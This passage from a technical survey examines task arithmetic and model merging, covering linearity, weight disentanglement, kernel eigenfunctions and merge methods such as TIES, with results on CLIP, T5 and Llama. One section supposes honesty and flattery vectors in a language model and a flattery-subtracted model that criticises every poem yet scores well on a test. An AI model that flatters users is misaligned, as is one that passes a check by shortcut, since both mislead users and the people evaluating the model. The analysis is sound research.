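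*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, compares the first epoch's change with the accumulated change. Their cosine similarity was above 0.8 after two epochs on every task and remained above 0.6 through the tenth. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the first epoch sets the general direction, but later epochs can still shift it considerably. Some of the similarity is automatic, since the accumulated change includes the first epoch's.

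Earlier experiments by the same group fit the gradient account better. The group divided a fixed amount of fine-tuning into rounds, merged the models after each round, and started the next round from the merged model. Merging more often gave better results across the tasks. This would be expected if task vectors act as gradients, because a gradient becomes less accurate the further the weights move from where it was computed.

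### Testing linearity directly

The gradient account describes how the weights move but doesn't establish whether the output is linear in them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP using post-hoc linearization. They fine-tuned the models on the eight image tasks in the usual way, then applied the resulting task vectors to the linearized network f(θ0) + τ·g instead of the real one. The two would have performed alike if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, but on single tasks the linearized networks were much less accurate at every model size.

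This wasn't enough to reject the linear explanation of task arithmetic, because curvature might affect a model's accuracy on its own task but have no effect when vectors are combined. So they also ran addition and negation on both versions, choosing the best scaling coefficient separately for each.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
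| Eight vectors added, real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Eight vectors added, linearized network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Normalized accuracy, real network | 76.5 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Normalized accuracy, linearized network | 81.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Target task after negation, real network | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Target task after negation, linearized network | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |

On ViT-B/32, adding the eight task vectors improved the real network by 23.0 points and the linearized one by 8.7, or 38% as much. The linearized network improved 48% as much as the real one on ViT-B/16 and 52% as much on ViT-L/14. A purely linear explanation therefore fails, because roughly half of the benefit of addition, and more on ViT-B/32, depends on curvature.

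The linearized networks did better at negation, forgetting more of the target task while their ImageNet accuracy stayed within a point of the real networks'. Their normalized accuracy after addition was also higher, but this measure favors them because it divides by their own single-task accuracy, which was lower. On ViT-B/32, the figures imply a single-task average of only about 70%.

These mixed results make sense because linearization removes every curved term at once, including the cross terms and each vector's own curvature. The test shows that the removed terms matter, but not that the cross terms are large. For example, suppose f = a² + b², again starting from (1, 1). Raising either weight by 1 adds 3 to the output, and raising both adds 6, so the effects add perfectly, with no interference. The function would still fail a linearization test, because the linear prediction for raising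 both is an increase of only 4.

In ViT-B/32, pairs of task vectors interfered with each other very little near the base weights and more once both coefficients exceeded 1. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to weight disentanglement. Their results contradict the claim that the network is linear over the length of a task vector. But they are consistent with the weaker claim that vectors combine well only in a neighbourhood of the base, which extends beyond the region where the linear approximation is accurate.

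The linear approximation may also work better when researchers measure slopes at the fine-tuned models rather than relying only on the base model. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) presents a merging method that does this. The method ranked all 57 combinations of two or more tasks from a set of six, and its ranking correlated strongly with the merged models' actual accuracy. This suggests that useful linear structure can exist near the fine-tuned weights even when predictions from the base model are poor.

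### Linearity between fine-tuned models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at what happens between two fine-tuned models, and at every layer instead of only the output. They compared two ways of mixing models that come from the same base. One averages the weights and runs the resulting network. The other runs both networks and averages their features, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. Cross-task linearity is the finding that the two give nearly the same features:

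features of (αθA + (1 − α)θB) ≈ α × features of θA + (1 − α) × features of θB

where α is now a mixing proportion between 0 and 1.

The experiments covered small networks on rotated digits and on subsets of CIFAR-100, then image transformers and T5 models, including fine-tuned models that Ilharco and colleagues had released. The two sets of features had cosine similarities close to 1 and nearly equal lengths. The two original models' features differed noticeably from each other, so they didn't match simply because fine-tuning had changed nothing. The match also didn't depend on linear connectivity, which fails here because models for different tasks don't perform equally well on either task.

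The model-merging paper *SyMerge* (2024) reports a separate check at the output of ViT-B/32's image encoder. It paired a model fine-tuned on SUN397 scenes with models for seven other tasks, and the cosine similarity stayed high for mixing proportions from 0.1 to 0.9.

For task addition, cross-task linearity implies that

f(θ0 + λ(τA + τB)) ≈ ½ f(θ0 + 2λτA) + ½ f(θ0 + 2λτB)

Zhou, Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.4 for each vector. At that setting, the features of a model with both vectors should be about the average of those of two models that each have 80% of one vector, and their measurements agreed. They then tested whether averaged features are enough to perform both tasks by averaging the features from the ninth block of two edited ViT-B/32 models and feeding the result into the remaining layers of the base model. This hybrid did well on both tasks, while a hybrid with features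 from only one of the edited models could do only that model's task.

To test negation in a similar way on ViT-L/14, they measured how a task vector changed the features at the nineteenth block, then subtracted that change from the base model's features without altering any weights. As they increased the coefficient, accuracy on the target task fell sharply while accuracy on the pre-training task hardly changed. Networks with the vector subtracted from the weights in their earlier layers behaved much the same, so over this range subtracting weights amounts to subtracting a change in features.

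The paper's theoretical result shows why distance matters. For an output that is a single number, the error in cross-task linearity is at most about

½ α(1 − α) × (largest curvature) × (distance between the two models)²

The toy function a·b reaches this limit exactly. Averaging the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (1.5, 1.5), where the function outputs 2.25. The average of the two original outputs is 2, so the gap is 0.25. The squared distance is 2 and the largest curvature is 1, so the formula also gives 0.25. For the closer pair (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the gap is only 0.0025.

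The same formula helps reconcile cross-task linearity with the failure of post-hoc linearization. Predicting a fine-tuned model from the slope at the base has a worst-case error of half the curvature times the squared length of the task vector. Averaging two models whose task vectors are equally long and at right angles has a worst-case error half as large. The tests also differ in strictness, since features can have a cosine similarity close to 1 and still fall on different sides of a decision boundary. A small error in the features can therefore reduce accuracy a lot. Zhou, Chen and colleagues accordingly claim approximate, not strict, linearity between fine-tuned models.

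In experiments with a small image network, features combined more linearly after more pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. The linearity seems to come mainly from the base model and to be available to any model fine-tuned from it, as the deflationary reading predicts.

### Evidence from large language models

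The tests so far used image classifiers and fairly small language models. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to much larger language models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. It scores how far changes in features depart from being linear in changes in weights. The whole models were not close to linear, but their submodules, the building blocks of the architecture, were nearly linear, with scores near zero.

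The toy function shows how both can be true. Its output is linear in a and in b separately, but not in the two together, because one stage feeds into the next. A deep network chains many such stages. Every input passes through these blocks whatever the task, so finding that each block is nearly linear is no evidence that any of them holds a particular skill or goal.

Other recent work on language models gives only limited evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) states that experiments have supported the linear approximation for pre-trained language models, but it relies on earlier papers for this. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes fine-tuning nearly linear by adding a penalty for moving away from the base weights. The linear theory then applies to the penalized models, but this leaves open how linear ordinary fine-tuning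 is.

A merge may fail even when the measured cross term is small. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that interference measured at the output of merged models does not track whether they collapse. The paper treats cross-task linearity as its closest precedent but draws a different conclusion from the small cross term. A collapse could depend on a small change in a sensitive part of the network, which would barely affect an average over features or outputs.

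### What a network without modules would do

Task arithmetic can work perfectly in a model with no separate parts for different tasks. For example, a model could multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results, with both weights starting at zero. Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 1 on (1, −1). Gradient descent ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5) for task A and (0.5, −0.5) for task B. Because the weights started at zero, these are also the task vectors. Their sum, (1, 0), gives 1 on both inputs. Subtracting task A's vector from the base weights instead gives −1 on task A's input and leaves the output on task B's input at 0.

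Both tasks changed both weights, so neither weight is specific to one task. The vectors don't interfere because the neural tangent kernel between the two inputs is zero. If task B's input were (1, 0) instead, its vector would be (1, 0) and the two vectors would interfere, even though the model would be just as linear. Their sum would give 2 on task A and 1.5 on task B, where both should be 1. The directions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) come from the training inputs and reflect no organisation inside the model, although one could call them modules.

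Near-linearity accounts for much of what the original task arithmetic experiments showed. A random vector had little effect on the target task, as expected in a nearly linear network. With a hundred million weights, the cosine between a random direction and any given gradient is typically around 0.0001, so there is almost no first-order effect. Near-linearity would also explain why negation took CLIP's accuracy on MNIST below chance. Fine-tuning raises the correct digit's score relative to the others, so reversing its effect lowers that score relative to the others.

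*Task Vector Bases* derives guarantees for addition and negation without assuming modules. It assumes that the vectors are short and overlap little, and that the losses curve only moderately. If C is the limit on a vector's squared length, L the limit on curvature and ε a measure of overlap, then averaging the vectors raises the loss on each task by at most LC(1 + ε) above that of the model fine-tuned for that task. Negation raises the loss on a control task by at most LC(3/2 + ε) above the base model's. The guarantee for addition is weak because, as the paper notes, the unedited base model's loss is already within LC of the fine-tuned model's, so the bound would hold even if addition achieved nothing. The bound explains why adding vectors does limited harm, but the gradient account is more useful for explaining why it helps.

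In the post-hoc linearization test on CLIP, the linear part alone supplied up to about half of the gain from adding task vectors. Linear effects add whether or not the tasks use separate components. The rest of the gain depends on curvature, and separate components could contribute to it by allowing large non-linear effects within a task but only small ones between tasks. However, a network that is only moderately curved near its base weights could give similar accuracies, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

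Even if fine-tuning is linear, a vector trained on digits will affect the network's outputs on satellite images unless the kernel between the two kinds of input is small along the directions that fine-tuning uses. Linearity also doesn't distinguish goals from other things a vector might encode. The effect of a vector trained towards a goal would add to the effects of other vectors whether or not the network represented that goal in a separate place.

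## What exactly do task vectors keep apart?

Where task arithmetic works well, each task vector mainly changes the network's behavior on inputs from its own task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. It would not be enough to separate two goals that apply to the same input.

### The definition

Call the set of inputs that belong to task t its domain. The definition assumes that no two domains overlap. A network is weight disentangled for T tasks if its output splits into a sum

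f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = g0(x) + g1(x; α1τ1) + … + gT(x; αTτT)

in which each part gt depends only on task t's vector and is zero for every input outside task t's domain. The remaining part, g0, depends on no task vector and is zero inside all the domains. For a picture of a digit, only the digit part is non-zero, so the model with all T vectors gives the same output as a model with the digit vector alone. For an input that belongs to none of the tasks, only g0 remains, and the output is the base model's.

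Disentanglement does not require the output to be linear in the weights. Suppose a toy network outputs a² for digits and b³ for satellite images, with both weights starting at 1. A digit vector that raises a by 1 takes the digit output from 1 to 4, and doubling the vector takes it to 9. The changes are 3 and 8, so the output is not linear in the weights. But the satellite output stays at 1 because b does not change, and the network is perfectly disentangled.

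Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement either, since the task vectors of a linearized network can still interfere with each other. According to Iurada and colleagues, disentanglement also requires each term τt·∇f(x; θ0) to be zero on the other tasks' inputs.

The definition also doesn't specify what a vector does inside its own domain, so a disentangled model can perform badly on every task. After the MNIST vector is negated, the model could answer at random or get the digits systematically wrong, and either would satisfy the definition. The below-chance MNIST score in the original experiments is therefore compatible with perfect disentanglement.

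Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic. But they define task arithmetic as the ability to change each task's outputs independently, and they show that this definition is equivalent to weight disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that the concept describes the desired outcome without explaining its cause. That seems right, so the more important questions are how far real networks have this property and where it comes from.

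### Measuring disentanglement

The disentanglement error compares a model that has one task vector with a model that has two. For classifiers, it is

ξ(α1, α2) = share of task 1's inputs on which adding α2τ2 changes the answer + share of task 2's inputs on which adding α1τ1 changes the answer

Each case starts from the model that already has the task's own vector. Here is an invented example with four pictures per task.

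| Picture | Own vector only | Both vectors | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Digit 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Digit 3 | 4 | 9 | No |
| Digit 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Satellite 1 | forest | forest | Yes |
| Satellite 2 | river | road | No |
| Satellite 3 | lake | lake | Yes |
| Satellite 4 | field | forest | No |

The predictions change for one of the four digits and two of the four satellite images, so the error is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error doesn't depend on the correct labels. If the third digit really is a 9, the satellite vector has fixed a mistake, but the change still counts as an error. The measure covers only the two tasks' own inputs, so researchers still need a control task to find out what happened on other inputs.

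The earlier finding that ViT-B/32's task vectors interfere little until both coefficients exceed 1 comes from this measure, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed with 2,048 test images per dataset and coefficients from −3 to 3. Some of the low error near the base weights is automatic, since at coefficients of zero all the models are the base model and give the same outputs. But the error also stays low at coefficients large enough to improve both tasks, which the shared starting point doesn't guarantee. The low-error region was wider in larger CLIP models, perhaps because each weight has to change less when there are more of them. A T5 model fine-tuned on film reviews and on question answering also had a clear low-error region.

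### Where the separation comes from

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment starting from random weights instead of CLIP's pre-trained ones, to test whether any network of this design would have the property. They also trained linearized versions of the same random networks.

| Average accuracy over eight tasks (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
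| Trained on one task | 48.5 | 40.6 | 18.0 |
| Eight vectors added | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Linearized, trained on one task | 27.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Linearized, eight vectors added | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

The ViT-B/32 networks learned their individual tasks moderately well, but adding their vectors left the combined network at 5.5%, about where it had been before any training. The disentanglement error was high.

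The linearized rows are more informative because these networks are exactly linear in their weights. The effects of the eight vectors add perfectly, yet the result is still no better than guessing. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain task arithmetic. The deflationary reading also depends on pre-training making the network respond to different kinds of input through largely separate directions in weight space.

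The experiment changes more than one thing at once. A network that starts from random weights has more to learn, so its task vectors are probably longer. Its single-task models are also weaker. The kind of pre-training seems to matter too. A ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet labels kept 52.2% normalized accuracy after addition, compared with 80.0% for CLIP's model of the same size. However, the ImageNet model needed a new output layer for each task.

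The neural tangent kernel describes linearized networks in more detail. Its values for every pair of inputs in a set form a matrix, and the eigenvectors of that matrix are patterns of change across the inputs. If the errors follow one of these patterns, a training step changes the outputs in the same pattern. The equivalent patterns over all possible inputs are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and everything a linearized network can learn is a sum of them.

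In an example with two digits and two satellite images, the kernel might be 1 between each picture and itself, 0.5 between the two digits, 0.2 between the two satellite images, and 0 between a digit and a satellite image. One pattern then raises the outputs on both digits, and another raises one and lowers the other. The satellite images have the same two patterns. Each pattern is zero on one kind of picture, so it is localized. If the kernel were 0.5 between every pair of different pictures, the dominant pattern would raise all four outputs together, and training on digits would also change the outputs on the satellite images.

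Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that tasks don't interfere in a linearized network if each task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own domain. They then estimated the eigenfunctions of ViT-B/32 from 200 images per dataset. With satellite images as the training task and cars as the control, the eigenfunctions were much stronger on the satellite images. In a randomly initialized network, the eigenfunctions were poorly localized to the training task.

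This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, because eigenfunctions that extend into another task's domain can cancel out there. They can't cancel, for example, in an untrained fully connected network whose inputs are spread evenly around a ring. Its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves that run all the way round the ring, so the network can't keep tasks on separate arcs apart.

### Strengthening the separation

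If task arithmetic works because of disentanglement, training that increases disentanglement should improve the arithmetic. Researchers have tried several such training methods, and the results also provide some evidence about the form the separation takes.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned models in the tangent space, training the linearized network itself so that the vectors would suit it, rather than linearizing afterward as in the post-hoc test. On ViT-B/32, adding eight of these vectors gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Negating a vector reduced accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and ImageNet accuracy was almost the same for both methods. The advantage when adding vectors shrank with model size, to 3.4 points on ViT-L/14.

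A linearized network takes two to three times as long to run as an ordinary one and about twice the memory to train. Linearizing also doesn't always improve results. When Iurada and colleagues tried it on T5-Large, task addition scored 69.4%, compared with 75.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Iurada and colleagues instead looked for weights they could change without disturbing other tasks. They scored each weight by how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities were to it. Removing the least sensitive 10%, chosen with data from one task, left accuracy on the other tasks largely intact, so the insensitive weights are largely the same across tasks. They then fine-tuned only insensitive weights, between 1% and 10% of the total. Most of these weights were in the parts of the attention layers that determine which pieces of the input the model combines.

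On ViT-B/32, this method raised accuracy after adding task vectors from 71.3% to 79.7%. LoTA, a rival method that selects the weights that matter for each task, reached only 64.9%, although it did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger CLIP models. This fits poorly with the idea that each task is a module in its own place. Vectors confined to insensitive weights probably change many of the same weights for every task, yet they interfere less than vectors built from task-specific weights.

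Liu and colleagues attribute disentanglement to a structure closer to modules, in which different tasks depend on entirely different features. They call this task-feature specialization, and they treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature. They prove that specialization is enough for disentanglement and that it makes the columns used by different tasks orthogonal. The proof assumes the linear approximation, which does not hold for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. They also acknowledge that real models rarely meet the condition because tasks often share features.

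As evidence, they show that the angles between columns in CLIP's ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence of specialization, because most pairs of columns in a random matrix with several hundred rows are also within a few degrees of a right angle, yet randomly initialized networks fail at task arithmetic.

Their practical method, OrthoReg, adds a training penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles and equal lengths. It raised ViT-B/32's accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4%. On ViT-L/14, normalized accuracy rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. Part of that rise seems to come from weaker single-task models. Dividing the combined model's accuracy by its normalized accuracy implies that they averaged about 88% with the penalty and 94% without it.

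The most direct approach is to penalize interference. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) measures interference as the average squared change that a task vector τ makes to a linearized network's outputs on another task's inputs. This equals τᵀGτ, where the matrix G summarizes the network's gradients on those inputs. G is far too large to store, so the paper approximates it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices. A dataset's owner can share these matrices without sharing the data.

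With this penalty, adding eight vectors to ViT-B/32 gave an accuracy of 86.0%, not far below the 90.9% average of the individual specialists. Accuracy was still 85.8% with every coefficient fixed at 1, compared with 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Porrello and colleagues also found that each vector had close to zero effect on other tasks' inputs. This separation was much less clear without the penalty.

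| ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning → modified | Accuracy after addition (%) | Target accuracy after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-space training (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues) | 71.4 → 76.5 | 24.0 → 10.9 |
| Insensitive weights only (Iurada and colleagues) | 71.3 → 79.7 | 24.0 → 11.0 |
| Orthogonal updates (Liu and colleagues) | 70.3 → 73.4 | 25.1 → 18.6 |
| Penalty on other tasks' inputs (Porrello and colleagues) | 73.5 → 86.0 | 20.4 → 3.4 |

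The models in the last row were linearized as well as penalized. In the same experiments, linearized training without the penalty reached 78.8% for addition and 9.3% for negation. The penalty added another 7.2 points for addition, which is good evidence that adding task vectors works because of their separation by input. But each vector was trained with summaries of the tasks it had to avoid disturbing. The experiment shows that developers can create the separation, but it gives less evidence of how much ordinary fine-tuning produces.

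The 3.4% after negation is slightly below the about 5% that untrained networks score on these tasks, so even this very clean negation may partly reverse the answers instead of erasing the ability to give them.

### When tasks agree, conflict or have nothing in common

All this work assumes tasks with separate inputs. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the relationship between two tasks affects the arithmetic, without assuming that the network is linear.

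The proofs cover only a very simple setting. The network is a transformer with one single-head attention layer, followed by a two-layer network. Each task has two possible labels and its own pattern, a direction μ in the space of tokens. Some tokens carry μ, others carry −μ, and the majority decides the label, much as a review might count as positive if it contains more praise than complaint. The remaining tokens don't affect the label. The proofs also require a wide enough network, large enough batches and long enough fine-tuning.

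The cosine similarity of the two tasks' patterns, ρ, measures how the tasks are related. They are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, contradictory if it is negative, and aligned if it is positive, in which case learning one helps with the other. The edited model has the full vector for task 1 and λ times the vector for task 2.

A simplified linear version shows where the results come from. If each task vector makes the network respond to its own task's pattern, the combined response points along μ1 + λμ2. The model's score is then 1 + λρ on task 1 and ρ + λ on task 2. The model answers correctly when its score is positive, and the training loss reaches zero at a score of 1.

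| Tasks | Scores on tasks 1 and 2 when adding (λ = 1) | Scores when subtracting (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, ρ = 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Aligned, ρ = 0.9 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Contradictory, ρ = −0.8 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.8 and −1.8 |

The theorems for the real, non-linear network give similar results. Addition works for irrelevant and aligned tasks if λ is at least 1 − ρ plus a small margin. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already improves performance on the second task. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ gives low error on both.

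Subtraction works for irrelevant and contradictory tasks if λ is not too strongly negative, though the paper is inconsistent about the upper end of the range for contradictory tasks. For aligned tasks, the theorem covers only a small positive or zero λ, and only if the alignment isn't too strong. Subtracting the vector of a closely aligned task damages the task the user wants to keep.

The guarantee for irrelevant tasks includes λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted and the network does badly on task 2 because it never learned that task. So although Li and colleagues call this unlearning, the theorem is partly about keeping a task out of a model, which is easier than removing one the model already performs.

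The theorem also assumes random initial weights, which seems to conflict with the failure of randomly initialized vision transformers. A likely explanation is that the theorem's data already represent irrelevant tasks by orthogonal patterns. Images don't come with their tasks separated this way, so pre-training has to separate them.

Li and colleagues tested all three cases on a pre-trained image transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. For task 2, they made colour uninformative in the irrelevant case, kept nearly the same link between colour and parity in the aligned case, and reversed the link in the contradictory case. They chose λ once for the best accuracy on both tasks and once for the largest gap between the two accuracies.

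| Tasks | Aiming for both: λ, accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 (%) | Aiming for task 1 only: λ, accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4, 91.8 and 88.4 | −0.6, 95.0 and 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.2, 95.6 and 92.5 | 0.0, 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6, 79.5 and 62.5 | −1.0, 94.2 and 5.0 |

The results match the theorem. Subtraction left accuracy on task 2 at about chance (50% with two labels) when the tasks were irrelevant to each other, but reduced it to 5.0% when they were contradictory.

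The colours may explain this result. A model that ignored the digit's shape and answered "odd" for red and "even" for green would score 95% on task 1 and 5% on task 2. The edited model scored 94.2% and 5.0%, which by accuracy alone made this the most successful unlearning of the three. But the edited model seems to have judged by colour and ignored parity, which both tasks were supposed to teach.

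### Two goals and one input

Weight disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, but objectives often require different outputs for the same input. Suppose a user shows a language model a weak poem and asks whether it is good. A task vector for honesty should make the model answer no, and one for flattery should make it answer yes.

The poem is in both domains, so if the honesty and flattery vectors are disentangled, the model with both must give the same answer as the model with honesty alone and the model with flattery alone. This is possible only if those two models agree, in which case there is no conflict to resolve. If the two single-vector models disagree on a share d of the same set of inputs, the model with both vectors can match at most one of them on each input where they disagree. The disentanglement error is therefore at least d, however the network is organized inside.

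This is an inference from the definition, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues make no claim about objectives. Weight disentanglement is a poor guide to separable goals in either direction. A network could have separate components for honesty and flattery, weigh one against the other for every poem, and still fail the test, so failing doesn't show that goals are inseparable. A network could also pass the test on digits and satellite images without having any goals.

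Li and colleagues' contradictory case is a useful check on the inference, because their theorem doesn't require the tasks to have separate inputs. When ρ is close to −1, the same token counts towards opposite labels in the two tasks, much as honesty and flattery call for opposite answers about the poem's faults. The theorem supports the inference, since no coefficient preserves both tasks. The experiment matches less closely, because an odd digit is odd in both tasks and only the colour shortcuts conflict. Even so, the best combined model did noticeably worse on both tasks.

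Subtraction looks more promising because, by the theorem, it works for contradictory tasks. But the coloured digits suggest how subtracting flattery from a model trained for honesty could go wrong. The model might criticise every poem, good or bad, and still score very well on a test made up of weak poems.

The aligned case may be the bigger obstacle to separating a goal from the skills that serve it. Flattering someone well and explaining something to them tactfully both require working out what they want to hear. If a flattery vector has strengthened that skill, it is aligned with tasks the developer wants to keep, and the theorem predicts that subtracting the vector will hurt performance on those tasks too. The prediction comes from a one-layer network with two labels, so it needs testing on models that have both the goal and the skill.

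## Why do some combinations of task vectors fail?

Ilharco and colleagues suggested that task vectors add well because they are nearly orthogonal, or close to right angles to each other. But some combinations of nearly orthogonal vectors fail badly. Near-orthogonality also doesn't show that each task has its own component, because unrelated changes to a large network are almost always nearly orthogonal.

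### Orthogonality is the default

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. If the vectors are random, about half the entry products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. With d entries, the typical size of the cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.3 for ten weights and 0.0001 for 100 million. Two random changes to a network of that size would therefore look perfectly separate by this measure, though neither does anything useful. A cosine of 0.05 would be 500 times the chance level, which would suggest that the two vectors share something, even though it looks like zero on a chart.

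In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) measured a floor and a ceiling for this comparison. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model with about eight billion weights, and AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out digital tasks in simulated apps and hidden tests check the result. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train one LoRA copy on the easiest tasks (difficulty 1), another on harder ones (difficulty 2), and a third on both sets together.

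The two specialists' task vectors were close to orthogonal, but they shared a small component that came from learning. Their cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with below 0.0001 for random LoRA updates of the same shape and about 0.8 for vectors from two points in the same training run. The specialists' similarity also rose during training, from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth.

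The specialists overlapped in about 65% of the weights they changed. This overlap is weak evidence about where the tasks are stored, because LoRA's product BA alters nearly every entry of each matrix it updates. In the shared weights, the two changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

McClendon merged the specialists with two methods, TIES (explained below) and RAM+, and compared the results with the jointly trained model. RAM+ averages the changes to weights that both specialists altered and amplifies the changes to weights that only one altered.

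| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6 | not available |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 12.5 | 0.38 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 13.7 | 0.52 |
| Trained jointly | 16.1 | 0.54 |
| TIES merge | 14.3 | 0.45 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5 | 0.46 |

The joint model completed 27 of the 168 test tasks and the RAM+ merge completed 26. McClendon found no significant difference in completed tasks between the merged and jointly trained models, but the sample was large enough to detect only a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the joint model's completion rate alone runs from 10.7% to 21.4%, and 63 of the tasks were so hard that the models completed almost none of them. Each model also came from a single training run. Despite their similar totals, the joint model and the RAM+ merge often succeeded on different tasks. They had 13 successes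 in common, while the joint model completed 14 tasks that the merge failed and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed.

Both merges scored significantly below the joint model on the share of checks passed, which is a finer measure. They scored 0.45, almost exactly midway between the two specialists. McClendon warns against treating this as a loss of capability when there is only one run per model, but one might expect it from averaging two mostly unrelated changes. The pair was also easy to merge, since the difficulty-2 specialist completed 29.8% of the easiest tasks, nearly as many as the 31.6% completed by the model trained on them.

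### Conflicts in single weights

Cosine similarity reduces millions of weights to one number, so researchers have also looked for interference in individual weights. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two sources, dilution and sign conflict. Dilution occurs when a weight matters a lot to one task, but small, unimportant changes from other tasks pull the average change towards zero. A sign conflict occurs when one task needs a weight to rise and another needs it to fall.

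Their method has three steps. It trims each task vector by keeping only its largest entries, usually the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and chooses the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages the changes that have that sign and ignores the others. Here is an invented example with three tasks and four weights, in which trimming keeps the two largest entries of each vector.

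| Weight | Task A | Task B | Task C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

Weights 1 and 3 each matter to only one task, and trimming keeps their changes from being diluted. Weight 2 has a sign conflict. The plain average of 0.1 suits neither task, whereas TIES keeps task A's full change and discards task B's.

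Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the top 20% of each vector hardly affected performance on the vector's own task, so most of the entries are dispensable. With coefficients chosen on validation data, TIES scored 73.6% on ViT-B/32 and 76.9% on T5-Large, compared with 70.1% and 73.3% for plain task arithmetic. But models trained on all the tasks together scored 88.9% and 88.1%, so trimming and voting closed no more than a quarter of the gap between task arithmetic and joint training.

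Sign conflicts are also a poor indicator of conflict between tasks. Yadav and colleagues found them even between models fine-tuned on the same task. In AppWorld, nearly half of the shared weights had opposite signs, yet the merged models completed about as many tasks as the joint model.

A conflict between task vectors can be necessary for their sum to work. In the earlier two-weight model that had no modules, the task vectors were (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their entries for the second weight have opposite signs, and the sum is correct on both tasks because those entries cancel. If a vote on the second weight went to task A, the merged vector would be (0.5, 0.5), which gives 1 on task A's input but 0 on task B's. The output depends on the combined effect of all the weights on a given input, which no weight-by-weight vote can account for.

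### Overlap in the main directions

A layer's weights form a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simpler components. Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output, with a strength called its singular value. Fine-tuning changes tend to have a few strong components and many weak ones, and two tasks can overlap in the strong ones even when the overall cosine between their task vectors is small.

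For example, suppose two task matrices each have one component of strength 3 and 91 components of strength 1. The strongest component is identical in both, and the others are all orthogonal. The shared component contributes 3² = 9 out of a total of 9 + 91 = 100, so the cosine is 0.09. Two tasks could therefore agree completely in the most important direction and still have a cosine in the range McClendon measured. McClendon acknowledges this limitation.

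*AdaRank* (2025) merged the full vectors of all tasks but one, then added components of the remaining task's vector. The strongest components tended to reduce that task's loss the most, but they also interfered substantially with the other tasks. Crisostomi describes a measure of this kind of overlap, Singular Task Interference, which compares the directions of the tasks' components and gives more weight to the strong ones.

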